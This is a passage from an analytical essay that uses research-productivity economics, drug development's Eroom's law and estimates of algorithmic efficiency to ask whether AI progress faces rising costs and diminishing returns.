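
The equation can be solved for the current doubling time, meaning the time a doubling would take if the growth rate stayed where it is:

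$$d(t) = d_{\text{new}} - (d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})\,e^{-\lambda g_R t}$$

The doubling time moves from its old value towards its new one, closing half of the remaining gap every $d_R/\lambda$ years, where $d_R$ is the new, longer doubling time of research effort. The table shows the example for three pairs of λ and β. All three have *r* = 1, so they start and finish at the same doubling times.

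| Years after effort growth falls from 3-fold to 1.5-fold | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = 0.5 | λ = β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 1 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| long run | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

When λ and β are small, the same eventual slowdown takes much longer to appear. After three years, the doubling time in the last column has risen by less than a quarter of its eventual increase.

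Earlier estimates suggest λ may well be small. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.1 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that also found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at the same time. Many of these estimates come from patents and national statistics, so they are only a loose guide to AI labs, but they suggest the left-hand column is at the fast end of the range.

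*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out the adjustment on the grounds that half of any gap closes within months while compute is growing fast, and only slightly more slowly after a slowdown. That is right if λ is near 1 and compute triples every year, since half the gap then closes in 7.6 months. If λ is 0.3, closing half the gap takes about two years at that growth rate, and nearly six if compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. In that case the forecast would show algorithmic progress slowing too early. The effect on training compute needs no such adjustment because it is immediate.

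If research effort stops growing, the doubling time never settles at a new long-run value. It lengthens by 8.3 × β months every year. Starting from 7.6 months, it reaches about 24 months after two years if β is 1, and about 11 months if β is 0.2. The rate of lengthening depends only on β, so doubling times can lengthen at very different rates for two technologies with the same return to research.

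### Diminishing returns by industry

Bloom and colleagues measured β for most of their cases. They set λ to 1, so research productivity is $\delta A^{-\beta}$. It falls at the rate $\beta g_A$, so β is that rate divided by the technology's growth rate. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. The table uses the values in their working paper, with the return to research and the factor $2^{\beta}$ calculated from them.

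| Case | β | Return to research (r) | Each doubling at constant effort, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times as long |
| Listed firms | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 1.9 to 3.5 times |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | 11 times |
| Cotton yields | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at the upper end of β | 0.5 to 5.7 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 13 to 111 times |
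| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 14 to 79 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 23 to 147 times |

The ranges for crops come from narrower and broader measures of research, and the ranges for firms come from different measures of output. There are no values for medicine, where the economists measured progress in absolute gains.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, despite chips' weaker diminishing returns, because the rate of decline is $\beta g_A$ and growth was much faster in chips. For the economy, a β of 3.4 multiplied by growth of 1.5% a year gives a fall of about 5% a year. For chips, a β of 0.2 multiplied by growth of 35% a year gives about 7%.

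In balanced growth with λ = 1, research productivity falls at the same rate as research effort rises, whatever β is, so we can't tell from the fall alone whether the extra research was worthwhile. A return to research of 5 means that chip density grew 5% for every 1% growth in research effort, which is an excellent return.

To check these numbers, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, recalculated them using two other ways of converting research spending into numbers of researchers. The figure for the US economy fell to about 2.5, and the figure for chips stayed at 0.2. For agriculture as a whole, β was between 1.5 and 2.8, well below the values for most single crops.

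The crop values are less reliable than they look because they rest on only about one doubling of yields, between 1960 and 2015, compared with more than twenty doublings of chip density. A claim that the next doubling of yields would take a hundred times as long extrapolates beyond anything in the data.

The table assumes that λ is 1. If growth was balanced, dividing the growth of technology by the growth of effort gives the right *r* whatever λ is. But if λ is really 0.5, the true β is half the value shown, and each doubling of US productivity at constant effort would take about three times as long as the last, rather than eleven times.

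Both β and *r* also depend on how progress is measured. If an engineer judges chips by a quality that rises with the square root of their density, that quality grows half as fast as density. *r* then drops from 5 to 2.5 and β doubles to 0.4, even though the research hasn't changed. An *r* of 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy therefore doesn't mean that chip researchers are seventeen times better at their work.

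In AI, too, time horizon and algorithmic efficiency can have different returns to research even when the same people improve both. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponential growth in inputs should eventually produce exponential growth in the technology. The ECI doesn't meet this criterion because steady progress on it is a straight line, so Cunningham and colleagues convert it to an exponential scale before using it.

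### What a steady doubling time can reveal

Suppose two technologies have both doubled every 7.6 months for five years. The first has constant returns (β = 0) and a research team of constant size. The second has β = 1 and λ = 1, and its research effort has tripled every year. If effort then stays at its current level for both, the first keeps doubling every 7.6 months, while the second takes 11 months to double and then 22 months to double again. We therefore can't tell from a steady doubling time alone whether returns are constant or rising effort has offset diminishing returns.

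Data on research effort can rule out some explanations but can't single one out. If effort has clearly grown many times over and the doubling time has not shortened, then Romer's version, with φ and λ both at 1, is wrong. But on a balanced path the data can identify only the ratio of λ to β, so all three columns of the adjustment table fit the same past. It is also possible that the extra effort made no difference (λ = 0) and that the technology improves at a constant rate for reasons nobody has measured.

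That last possibility is hard to rule out statistically, even though it sounds far-fetched. Erdil and colleagues say any measure of research effort should at least outperform it, and report that often no available measure does. This is partly because it is unclear what to count. For chess software, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrower group usually grows much faster, which makes the return to research look lower.

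To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need a record of effort and at least four observations of the technology over the same period, or more if the data are noisy. Most importantly, effort must have grown at different rates at different times. A slowdown in inputs would provide that variation. Until then, steady exponential growth in both effort and the technology makes the two parameters very hard to estimate separately.

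Dividing the two growth rates can also give the wrong *r* soon after a change. Three years into the slowdown above, with λ and β at 0.2, technology doubles every 10.4 months and research effort every 20.5. Assuming balanced growth would then give an *r* of about 2, when the true value is 1. Erdil and colleagues show more generally that this method works well when λ is large and can mislead when λ is small.

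Growth can stay steady for a long time even when most of it comes from temporary sources. Income per person in the United States has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years. Jones calculates that population growth, the only source in the model that can continue indefinitely, accounts for about a fifth of growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better match of people to jobs and a growing share of people doing research. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of 1%. That share could triple again, perhaps several more times, but it can't exceed 100%.

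## What does the rising cost of new drugs suggest about AI?

Chip companies and drug companies both spent more and more on research. Chip companies got steady doublings, but drug companies brought out roughly the same number of new drugs each year until about 2010. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) named the pattern in drug research Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*.

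Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of R&D spending halved about every nine years. The count includes both chemical compounds and biologics, which are medicines made from living cells. The spending is that of the drug and biotech industries, adjusted for inflation. Over sixty years, this amounts to a fall by a factor of $2^{60/9}$, or about 100, which matches the fall Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Annual approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 without declining, while spending per drug grew by about 8% a year.

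The tools of drug research improved enormously over the same decades. According to Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), the number of drug-like molecules that chemists could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the labour needed to work out a protein's structure fell by a factor of at least a thousand.

In the research equation, *A* would be the stock of approved drugs and *dA/dt* the number of approvals a year. Annual approvals stayed flat while spending rose a hundredfold. Unless extra research achieved almost nothing (λ near zero), φ must have been below zero, meaning that even adding a fixed number of drugs became harder. In chips, by contrast, φ was about 0.8.

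The count probably exaggerates the decline. It corrects spending for inflation but not for rising pay, so part of the increase paid for higher salaries instead of more researchers. It also counts an approval today the same as one in the 1960s, and a breakthrough the same as a drug with marginal benefits. Bloom and colleagues measured years of life saved, and found slower declines for heart disease and for cancer as a whole.

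### The four causes

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes of Eroom's law. The "better than the Beatles" problem is that each new drug has to improve on all the older ones, most of which are now cheap generics. It is as if a new band could sell records only by outdoing the Beatles, whose albums cost almost nothing. The "cautious regulator" problem began in 1962, when Congress tightened drug approval after the thalidomide disaster. Later scandals led to more requirements, which regulators rarely loosened.

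"Throw money at it" is the industry's habit of responding to problems by adding staff and raising budgets, which high profits made affordable. The last cause, the "basic research–brute force bias", is a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the automated screening of huge chemical libraries improve a drug's chances of working in patients.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell tells Lubroth that he still considers these causes broadly right for 1950 to 2010. But he would rename the "cautious regulator" cause, because regulators reflect what society will accept, and few people would want to go back to the 1950s, when doctors treated many patients as experimental material.

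In a later essay, Scannell attributes the rising cost of new drugs mainly to generics, which made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Once good generics exist for a disease, a new drug has to be much better to earn back its cost, so companies move to diseases where research has a poor record, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Scannell sees no shortage of ideas, since the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and many biological targets remain unexploited.

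### Why better tools did not help

Scannell and Bosley model drug research as a series of tests that separate the few candidates that could win approval from the many that could not. Each test passes some share of the good candidates (its true positive rate, TPR) and, by mistake, some share of the bad ones (its false positive rate, FPR). After three rounds of testing, in the laboratory, in animals and in patients, the ratio of good to bad candidates is

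$$\frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}} = \left(\frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}}\right)_{\text{start}} \times \frac{TPR_1}{FPR_1} \times \frac{TPR_2}{FPR_2} \times \frac{TPR_3}{FPR_3}$$

Suppose there is one good drug candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and each of three successive tests passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad. Each test improves the ratio of good to bad eightfold, so the three together improve it 512-fold, leaving about two bad candidates for every good one. If each test instead passes 20% of the bad candidates, the three together improve the ratio 64-fold, leaving about 16 bad candidates for every good one.

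A test's quality is its predictive validity, meaning the correlation between its results and how the drug candidates would do in patients. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a company can screen.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a company tests *N* candidates and picks the one with the best result. If test results and true quality both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of its pick, in standard deviations above the average, is

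$$\rho \times m(N)$$

where *m(N)* is the highest value to expect among *N* random draws. This value grows very slowly, from about 3.24 for a thousand candidates to 3.85 for ten thousand. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the pick 20% better. To get the same improvement with the old test, the company would have to screen about 12,000 candidates instead of 1,000. With a poorer test, going from 0.3 to 0.4 would be worth about 75 times as many candidates.

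Scannell and Bosley suspect that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Researchers used animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to find drugs that worked in people. Those drugs are now generics, so there is little money in using the models again. The remaining diseases have laboratory models that predict poorly, and a fall in the average quality of tests could have cancelled out the gains in speed. The theory fits the history well but is hard to check, because drug companies never directly measure how closely most models' results correlate with results in people.

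Scannell expects AI to have only a modest near-term effect on drug research, since AI trained on data from a poor disease model will produce wrong answers faster. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor in The Century of Biology, is more hopeful. It notes that drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, and AI might bring a gain of that kind. According to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026), drug companies have not yet achieved the promised savings from AI at scale.

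### The recovery after 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell's essay cites Ringel and colleagues (2020), who found a modest rise in drugs per billion dollars. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since around 2010, but each new drug suits fewer patients, partly because more new drugs treat rare diseases. Many rare diseases come from a single faulty gene, which makes it easier to build a laboratory model that predicts well. The recovery therefore fits Scannell's explanation, but it began before Scannell and Bosley published their theory in 2016, and it could have other causes.

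Scannell told Lubroth in an interview that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010. *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that Eroom's law has steadily continued and attributes this to Scannell, but the interview is better evidence of his view. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half of them with the special status it gives to drugs for rare diseases, according to its *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. It approved 50, 37, 55 and 50 in the years 2021 to 2024, according to SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*.

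Deloitte estimates that the 20 large drug companies it follows spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, including failures, up 20% from $2.23 billion in 2024. A single year is weak evidence that the old decline has resumed, especially since part of the increase came from a 4.6% fall in the number of drugs in late-stage development. The expected return on these drugs was 7.0%, or 2.9% without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs.

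Drug research is a useful financial precedent for the argument's third premise, that inputs can't keep growing at the same rate. For around half a century, growing profits paid for the rising cost of research, which let companies make up for falling research productivity, but they couldn't do this indefinitely. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending. R&D spending is now higher than net income, and financial returns have been falling since about 2000.

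### Scaling laws

AI has diminishing returns of its own, which researchers describe with scaling laws. When developers train larger and larger models with the same methods, the models' errors fall along a power law:

$$L = k\,T^{-a}$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, *T* is training compute, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Doubling the compute always multiplies the loss by $2^{-a}$. If *a* is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. The next 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, to a hundred times the original compute. Equal percentage cuts in the loss therefore need equal multiples of compute. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) cites research that found smooth power laws over more than a millionfold range.

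These diminishing returns are not new. In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib that feeding models more data brought sharply diminishing returns, much as a student who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would learn far less from the next hundred. Journalists were reporting at the time that a new OpenAI model had fallen short of expectations. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns to data had diminished from the start, and that developers had used the power laws to plan their models. Epoch AI's data show that progress on the ECI sped up that year, rather than the lull Sumner suspected.

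Scaling laws describe what more compute achieves when methods stay the same. New methods let the same compute achieve more, and ideas are getting harder to find if each further improvement of this kind takes more research than the last. A developer could need much more compute for each gain under fixed methods and still find new methods as easily as ever.

Scaling laws are also compatible with a constant doubling time. Suppose each doubling of time horizon takes three times as much effective compute as the last. A developer that triples its effective compute every four months then gets a doubling every four months. But if its methods and the price of computing stay the same, a $100 million training run will be followed by runs that cost $300 million, $900 million and $2.7 billion. The cost per doubling rises exponentially.

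### What a gain in AI capability costs

The cost of a model's final training run is a poor guide to the cost of a capability gain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12% and 23% of this spending. All three estimates have wide margins of error and measure money rather than operations, but even the highest share is well below half.

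Most of a drug's development cost goes on testing candidates in people, while most of an AI developer's R&D computing goes on work before the final training run. *AI Versus Eroom's Law* cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which the three phases of clinical trials account for about 68% of out-of-pocket development costs, and work before the trials for only 7%.

Anthropic's accounts give a more recent but cruder figure. According to the research firm Sacra, the company's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 14 ECI points a year. If they improved at that rate in both periods, they gained about 10.5 points in each, or about 2.1 doublings of time horizon at five points per doubling.

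| First nine months of | Compute and infrastructure | Per ECI point | Per doubling of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2026 | $18.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $9.0 billion |

These amounts overstate research costs because they include the computing that serves Anthropic's customers. The growth rate may also be too high, if customers took a larger share of the computing in 2026. The figures cover only Anthropic, while the ECI trend follows the best models from all companies. Still, the increase is so large that the cost of a capability gain very probably rose. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the cost per ECI point rose 4.3-fold in a year, doubling in less than six months, while the cost of a new drug took nine years to double.

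By this measure, Eroom's law is far steeper in AI than in drug research. But the result depends on the unit, as it did for transistors. At 2.8 doublings a year, time horizon grows about sevenfold, and so does the number of minutes added each year. Spending grew only 4.3-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.6 times as many extra minutes in 2026 as in 2025. In drug research, by contrast, each dollar bought fewer drugs even in absolute terms.

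The cost per doubling is what matters for doubling times. The futurist Ramez Naam, a sceptic about runaway AI progress, similarly argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to keep improving much faster than almost any other technology.

How fast costs rise also affects how long a developer can keep paying. Spending per drug took sixty years to rise a hundredfold, while Anthropic's computing bill, at 4.3-fold a year, would take a little over three years.

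### A benchmark near its ceiling

El Louadi makes a more dramatic case for diminishing returns, using figures in which annual spending on AI R&D rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, falls from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Spending per point gained therefore rises from $3.2 billion to $69 billion, more than twentyfold.

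Spending accounts for a factor of 4.8 in that increase, and the shrinking gains account for a factor of 4.5. But the gains would have shrunk even if AI had improved at a constant pace, because no model can score above 100%. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows the effect. Suppose a model starts at a score of 50%, and its capability, measured against the benchmark's difficulty, rises by exactly one unit every year:

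| Year | α(C − D) | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

The yearly gain falls by seven eighths even though progress never slows. A small gain near the top of the scale can also be a large improvement. Going from 88% to 91.6% removes 30% of a model's errors, about the same share as the 29% removed by going from 44% to 60%.

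Progress on the ECI, which avoids this problem, almost doubled in speed after April 2024, while gains on MMLU were shrinking. If spending rose 4.8-fold while the rate of progress nearly doubled, the cost per ECI point rose about two and a half times, not twentyfold.

Even that is uncertain because the spending figures are weak. They come mainly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies, so they may partly reflect money raised rather than money spent on research. The 2025 figure is a projection.

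El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling loss as evidence that AI is not improving itself. But El Louadi calculated the curve from the growth of training compute, using a scaling law, rather than from measured losses. A curve calculated this way would look smooth however much AI systems were contributing to research, so it can't show whether AI is improving itself.

### Do the four causes apply to AI?

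The "better than the Beatles" problem has a partial counterpart in AI. Last year's capabilities become cheap, as old drugs do, and rivals can catch up without repeating all of the research. Denain and Wu point out that a company could learn from the leaders what works and match their results for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence that this happens is mixed. MiniMax used a larger share of its R&D computing for final training runs than OpenAI did, as expected of a company that can skip experiments, but Z.ai did not. If copying is cheap, leading developers may struggle to earn back what they spend on research.

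But existing products hold back drug research more than AI research, for two reasons. First, a patient whose blood pressure is controlled by a generic has little use for a better pill, while people can use a better AI model for work the old one couldn't do. Second, an excellent blood pressure drug is little help in finding a treatment for Alzheimer's, while AI developers reuse code, data and methods from earlier models to build the next one. Cheap old models may therefore reduce the money available for AI research, but they are less likely than old drugs to push researchers towards problems they can't make progress on.

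AI has little that corresponds to the cautious regulator. Testing a drug in people takes years and has become extremely expensive. *AI Versus Eroom's Law* quotes the co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who recalls that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. A drug also counts towards Eroom's law only once the FDA has approved it, whereas researchers can measure a model's time horizon before it goes on sale. If governments required long trials for AI models, this would delay sales and reduce the income that pays for research, but it would have much less direct effect on the capabilities of models inside the laboratory.

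The "throw money at it" explanation is the closest match to AI. Drug companies spent heavily on research while returns were high, and AI developers are doing so now. Some of the extra money probably pays for duplicated work. Scannell sees this in cancer research, where the prospect of high prices has drawn so many companies to the same few targets that the average company probably earns little. Rival AI laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so they are likely to rediscover one another's results. This duplication lowers λ in the research equation. It would raise the cost of each gain by itself, so a rising cost does not prove that ideas are getting harder to find.

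AI developers also depend on income to keep their budgets growing. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, down from 2.08 times in the second. Anthropic's profit margin fell too, which the company blames mostly on expensive short-term computing contracts. One quarter is weak evidence about the long run, but this kind of pressure eventually held back spending on drugs.

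The brute force bias currently applies least well to AI, because brute force has worked. Scaling laws let developers use small, cheap training runs to estimate how well a large one will perform. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, these small runs have high predictive validity. Developers can also test the finished model, while drug companies must rely on mice and cell cultures until late in the process.

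This advantage could shrink. A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. In the Econlib discussion, Gwern listed several possible explanations for the reported disappointments of 2024, including that the new models predicted text as well as expected but did no better on benchmarks, and that benchmark scores rose but users saw no benefit. METR already considers its time horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Tasks that take people weeks are slow to run and hard to score, so developers may come to rely on short tests that predict performance on long tasks badly. Scannell and Bosley's result suggests that even a small drop in the quality of those tests could cancel out a large increase in the number of experiments. Of the four causes, this one is most likely to make AI research resemble drug research as models improve.

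### Cheaper computing and cheaper capabilities

Drug development became more expensive in real terms while AI's main input became cheaper. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls because better algorithms need fewer operations and better chips perform more operations per dollar. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, the training cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $24 million after one year and $1.3 million after three.

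Users also benefit from falling AI prices. Gwern noted in 2024 that the price of model-generated text could fall by more than 99% in a short time, partly because developers had discovered that small models improve a great deal when trained on much more data. A generic drug usually settles at about 10% of the branded version's price. That drop is also large, but it happens only once and doesn't lower the cost of developing the next drug.

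The falling cost of old capabilities is compatible with a rising cost of new ones. Eroom's law concerns the cost of the next drug, and its counterpart in AI is the cost of the next doubling. Cheaper computing and better algorithms hold that cost down without necessarily stopping it from rising. The growth rate of training spending, $g_S$, depends on them as follows:

$$g_S = g_{A \times T} - g_A - g_P$$

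Here $g_{A \times T}$, $g_A$ and $g_P$ are the growth rates of effective compute, algorithmic efficiency and computation per dollar. Suppose a developer wants twelve times as much effective compute every year. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, the developer's training budget has to grow 2.9-fold a year. If algorithmic progress stopped, the budget would have to grow 8.6-fold a year.

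## How fast have AI algorithms improved?

AI developers have roughly tripled algorithmic efficiency every year for more than a decade, which is the rate used in the last example. That record is the main evidence against the view that AI research is running out of ideas. The exact rate is very uncertain. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

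### Two ways to measure algorithmic efficiency

One approach treats algorithmic progress as a residual. Researchers collect models with known training compute, release dates and test scores, estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. The simplest version plots how much training compute it took each year to reach a fixed level of capability. Anson Ho calls this "lines on a graph" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). It needs few assumptions, but there are usually only a few models at any one level, so a single pair can distort the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise $5^{12}$-fold in a year, or about 240 million-fold.

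The other approach is to run an experiment that measures how much compute today's methods need to reach a fixed target, such as an old model's score. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), for example, matched AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. With retraining, researchers don't have to guess companies' compute budgets. But only small, old models are cheap enough to retrain many times, and outsiders can use only the methods that developers have published.

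### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used the residual approach on 231 language models. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Then they fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training data both go further as time passes:

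$$L = \frac{b}{(N e^{pt})^{x}} + \frac{c}{(D e^{qt})^{y}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), *D* the amount of training text and *t* the time in years. The constants *b*, *c*, *x* and *y* describe ordinary scaling, while *p* and *q* are the rates at which better methods increase the effective values of *N* and *D*. If *p* is 0.5, a model built a year later performs as though it had 65% more parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate *p* + *q*.

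The resulting doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Later writers round the gain to threefold. Epoch AI gives a much wider range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so it cannot show a gradual slowdown. Ho and colleagues therefore also tested a single change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. In every case the later period had the shorter doubling time, though the difference was large only for 2017. The test has too little statistical power to rule out small changes in either direction, but it provides no evidence that progress was slowing by 2023.

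Algorithms accounted for a shrinking share of the improvement in the best models over these years. The paper considers whether progress after the Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) was less important, or whether innovation was declining generally, but finds it more convincing that spending on compute rose sharply. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Some of the algorithmic progress came in large single steps. The Transformer was equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

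### From three times a year to ten

The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also put a lot of work into post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length. Two estimates aim to cover the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found a gain of 3.5-fold a year, though Epoch AI lists the same work as 3-fold. Anson Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year. Ho's review also includes the 2025 study behind the ECI, on which Ho was lead author, and a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher.

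| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | 7 to 8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 5 months |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3 months |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 4 months |

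The table is not evidence of an acceleration. Ho's 10-fold figure is a personal judgement that weighs the other estimates and allows for post-training, and Ho admits that it might be different on another day. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and the 2024 study excluded such gains by design. Even the estimates meant to include post-training capture little of it, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it.

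The studies also define capability differently. The 2024 study scored models on predicting ordinary text, and the later ones scored them on benchmarks. Developers can train on material that resembles a benchmark's questions, which raises scores faster than it improves a model's ability to predict Wikipedia text. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ignoring the large model's training compute makes this look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

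Statistical assumptions matter just as much. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could bias the result either way, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thinks "several times per year" is right. A simple comparison supports that estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025 used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and does far better on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Therefore, 3-fold a year is a reasonable working figure, and 10-fold is possible but much less well supported.

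### Training GPT-2 again

GPT-2 is small enough for hobbyists to retrain, so it has the best record of repeated attempts to reach the same performance target. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

This figure refers to time on fixed hardware, though people often read it as a fall in compute. According to METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), it includes techniques that make a chip perform the same operations faster, such as storing numbers with fewer digits. The number of operations fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. Faster execution accounts for the rest of the 700-fold gain. The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency for this target was therefore 16 to 18 months, twice as long as the 700-fold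 figure suggests.

The dollar cost of training has also fallen, partly because chips became cheaper. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024 and for about $73 by January 2026, a figure Simon Willison (2026) reprinted on his blog. Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, breaks down the fall to $672. Computing became about ten times cheaper, Karpathy used about a third as many operations, and the remaining factor of two or so came from running them more efficiently. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

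The cost fell about 2.3-fold a year up to 2024 and roughly 3-fold a year or faster after that. If anything, the decline sped up, but two things weaken the comparison. Karpathy's two runs aimed at different tests of GPT-2's ability, and many of the later savings came from a competition that began in 2024 and brought far more people to the problem.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition set out in Keller Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, entrants must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard set of web text as fast as they can, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was Karpathy's version of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

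The first few times in the table come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the March 2026 time comes from METR. Yiping Wang (2026) reported the June record, which came from a project that uses AI to do AI research.

| Date | Record time | Time for speed to double, at the pace since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 months |
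| July 2025 | still about 3 minutes | almost no progress |
| about October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 9 months |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 7 months |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | about 20 months |

Progress was extremely fast for eight months, then nearly stopped, then resumed. The last row covers too short a period to mean much. Over the whole period from January 2025 to June 2026, speed doubled about every 14 months.

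The gains from individual records shrank abruptly, and only once. In a July 2026 note on the cost of these improvements, METR (2026) puts the break at about the 19th record. The 33-fold speedup up to April 2026 averages roughly 16% per record before that point and a little over 1% after it. No later record gained more than 8%, but the average gain has held steady since the break. That steadiness is some evidence against continually shrinking gains, although a record is not a fixed unit. METR suspects that the threshold for a worthwhile submission has fallen as big improvements have become rare, and two leading contributors said that there were fewer ideas left. These figures don't measure whether each gain also took more work.

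METR's classification of the records explains the break. With help from an AI model, a METR researcher sorted 77 records by how non-obvious the idea was and where it came from. Some contributors imported a technique from a paper or a software library. Others adapted an existing technique substantially, or invented something new. Gains multiply, so the speedup up to March 2026 splits into factors:

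$$6.7 \text{ (imported)} \times 3.0 \text{ (adapted)} \times 1.6 \text{ (invented)} \approx 31$$

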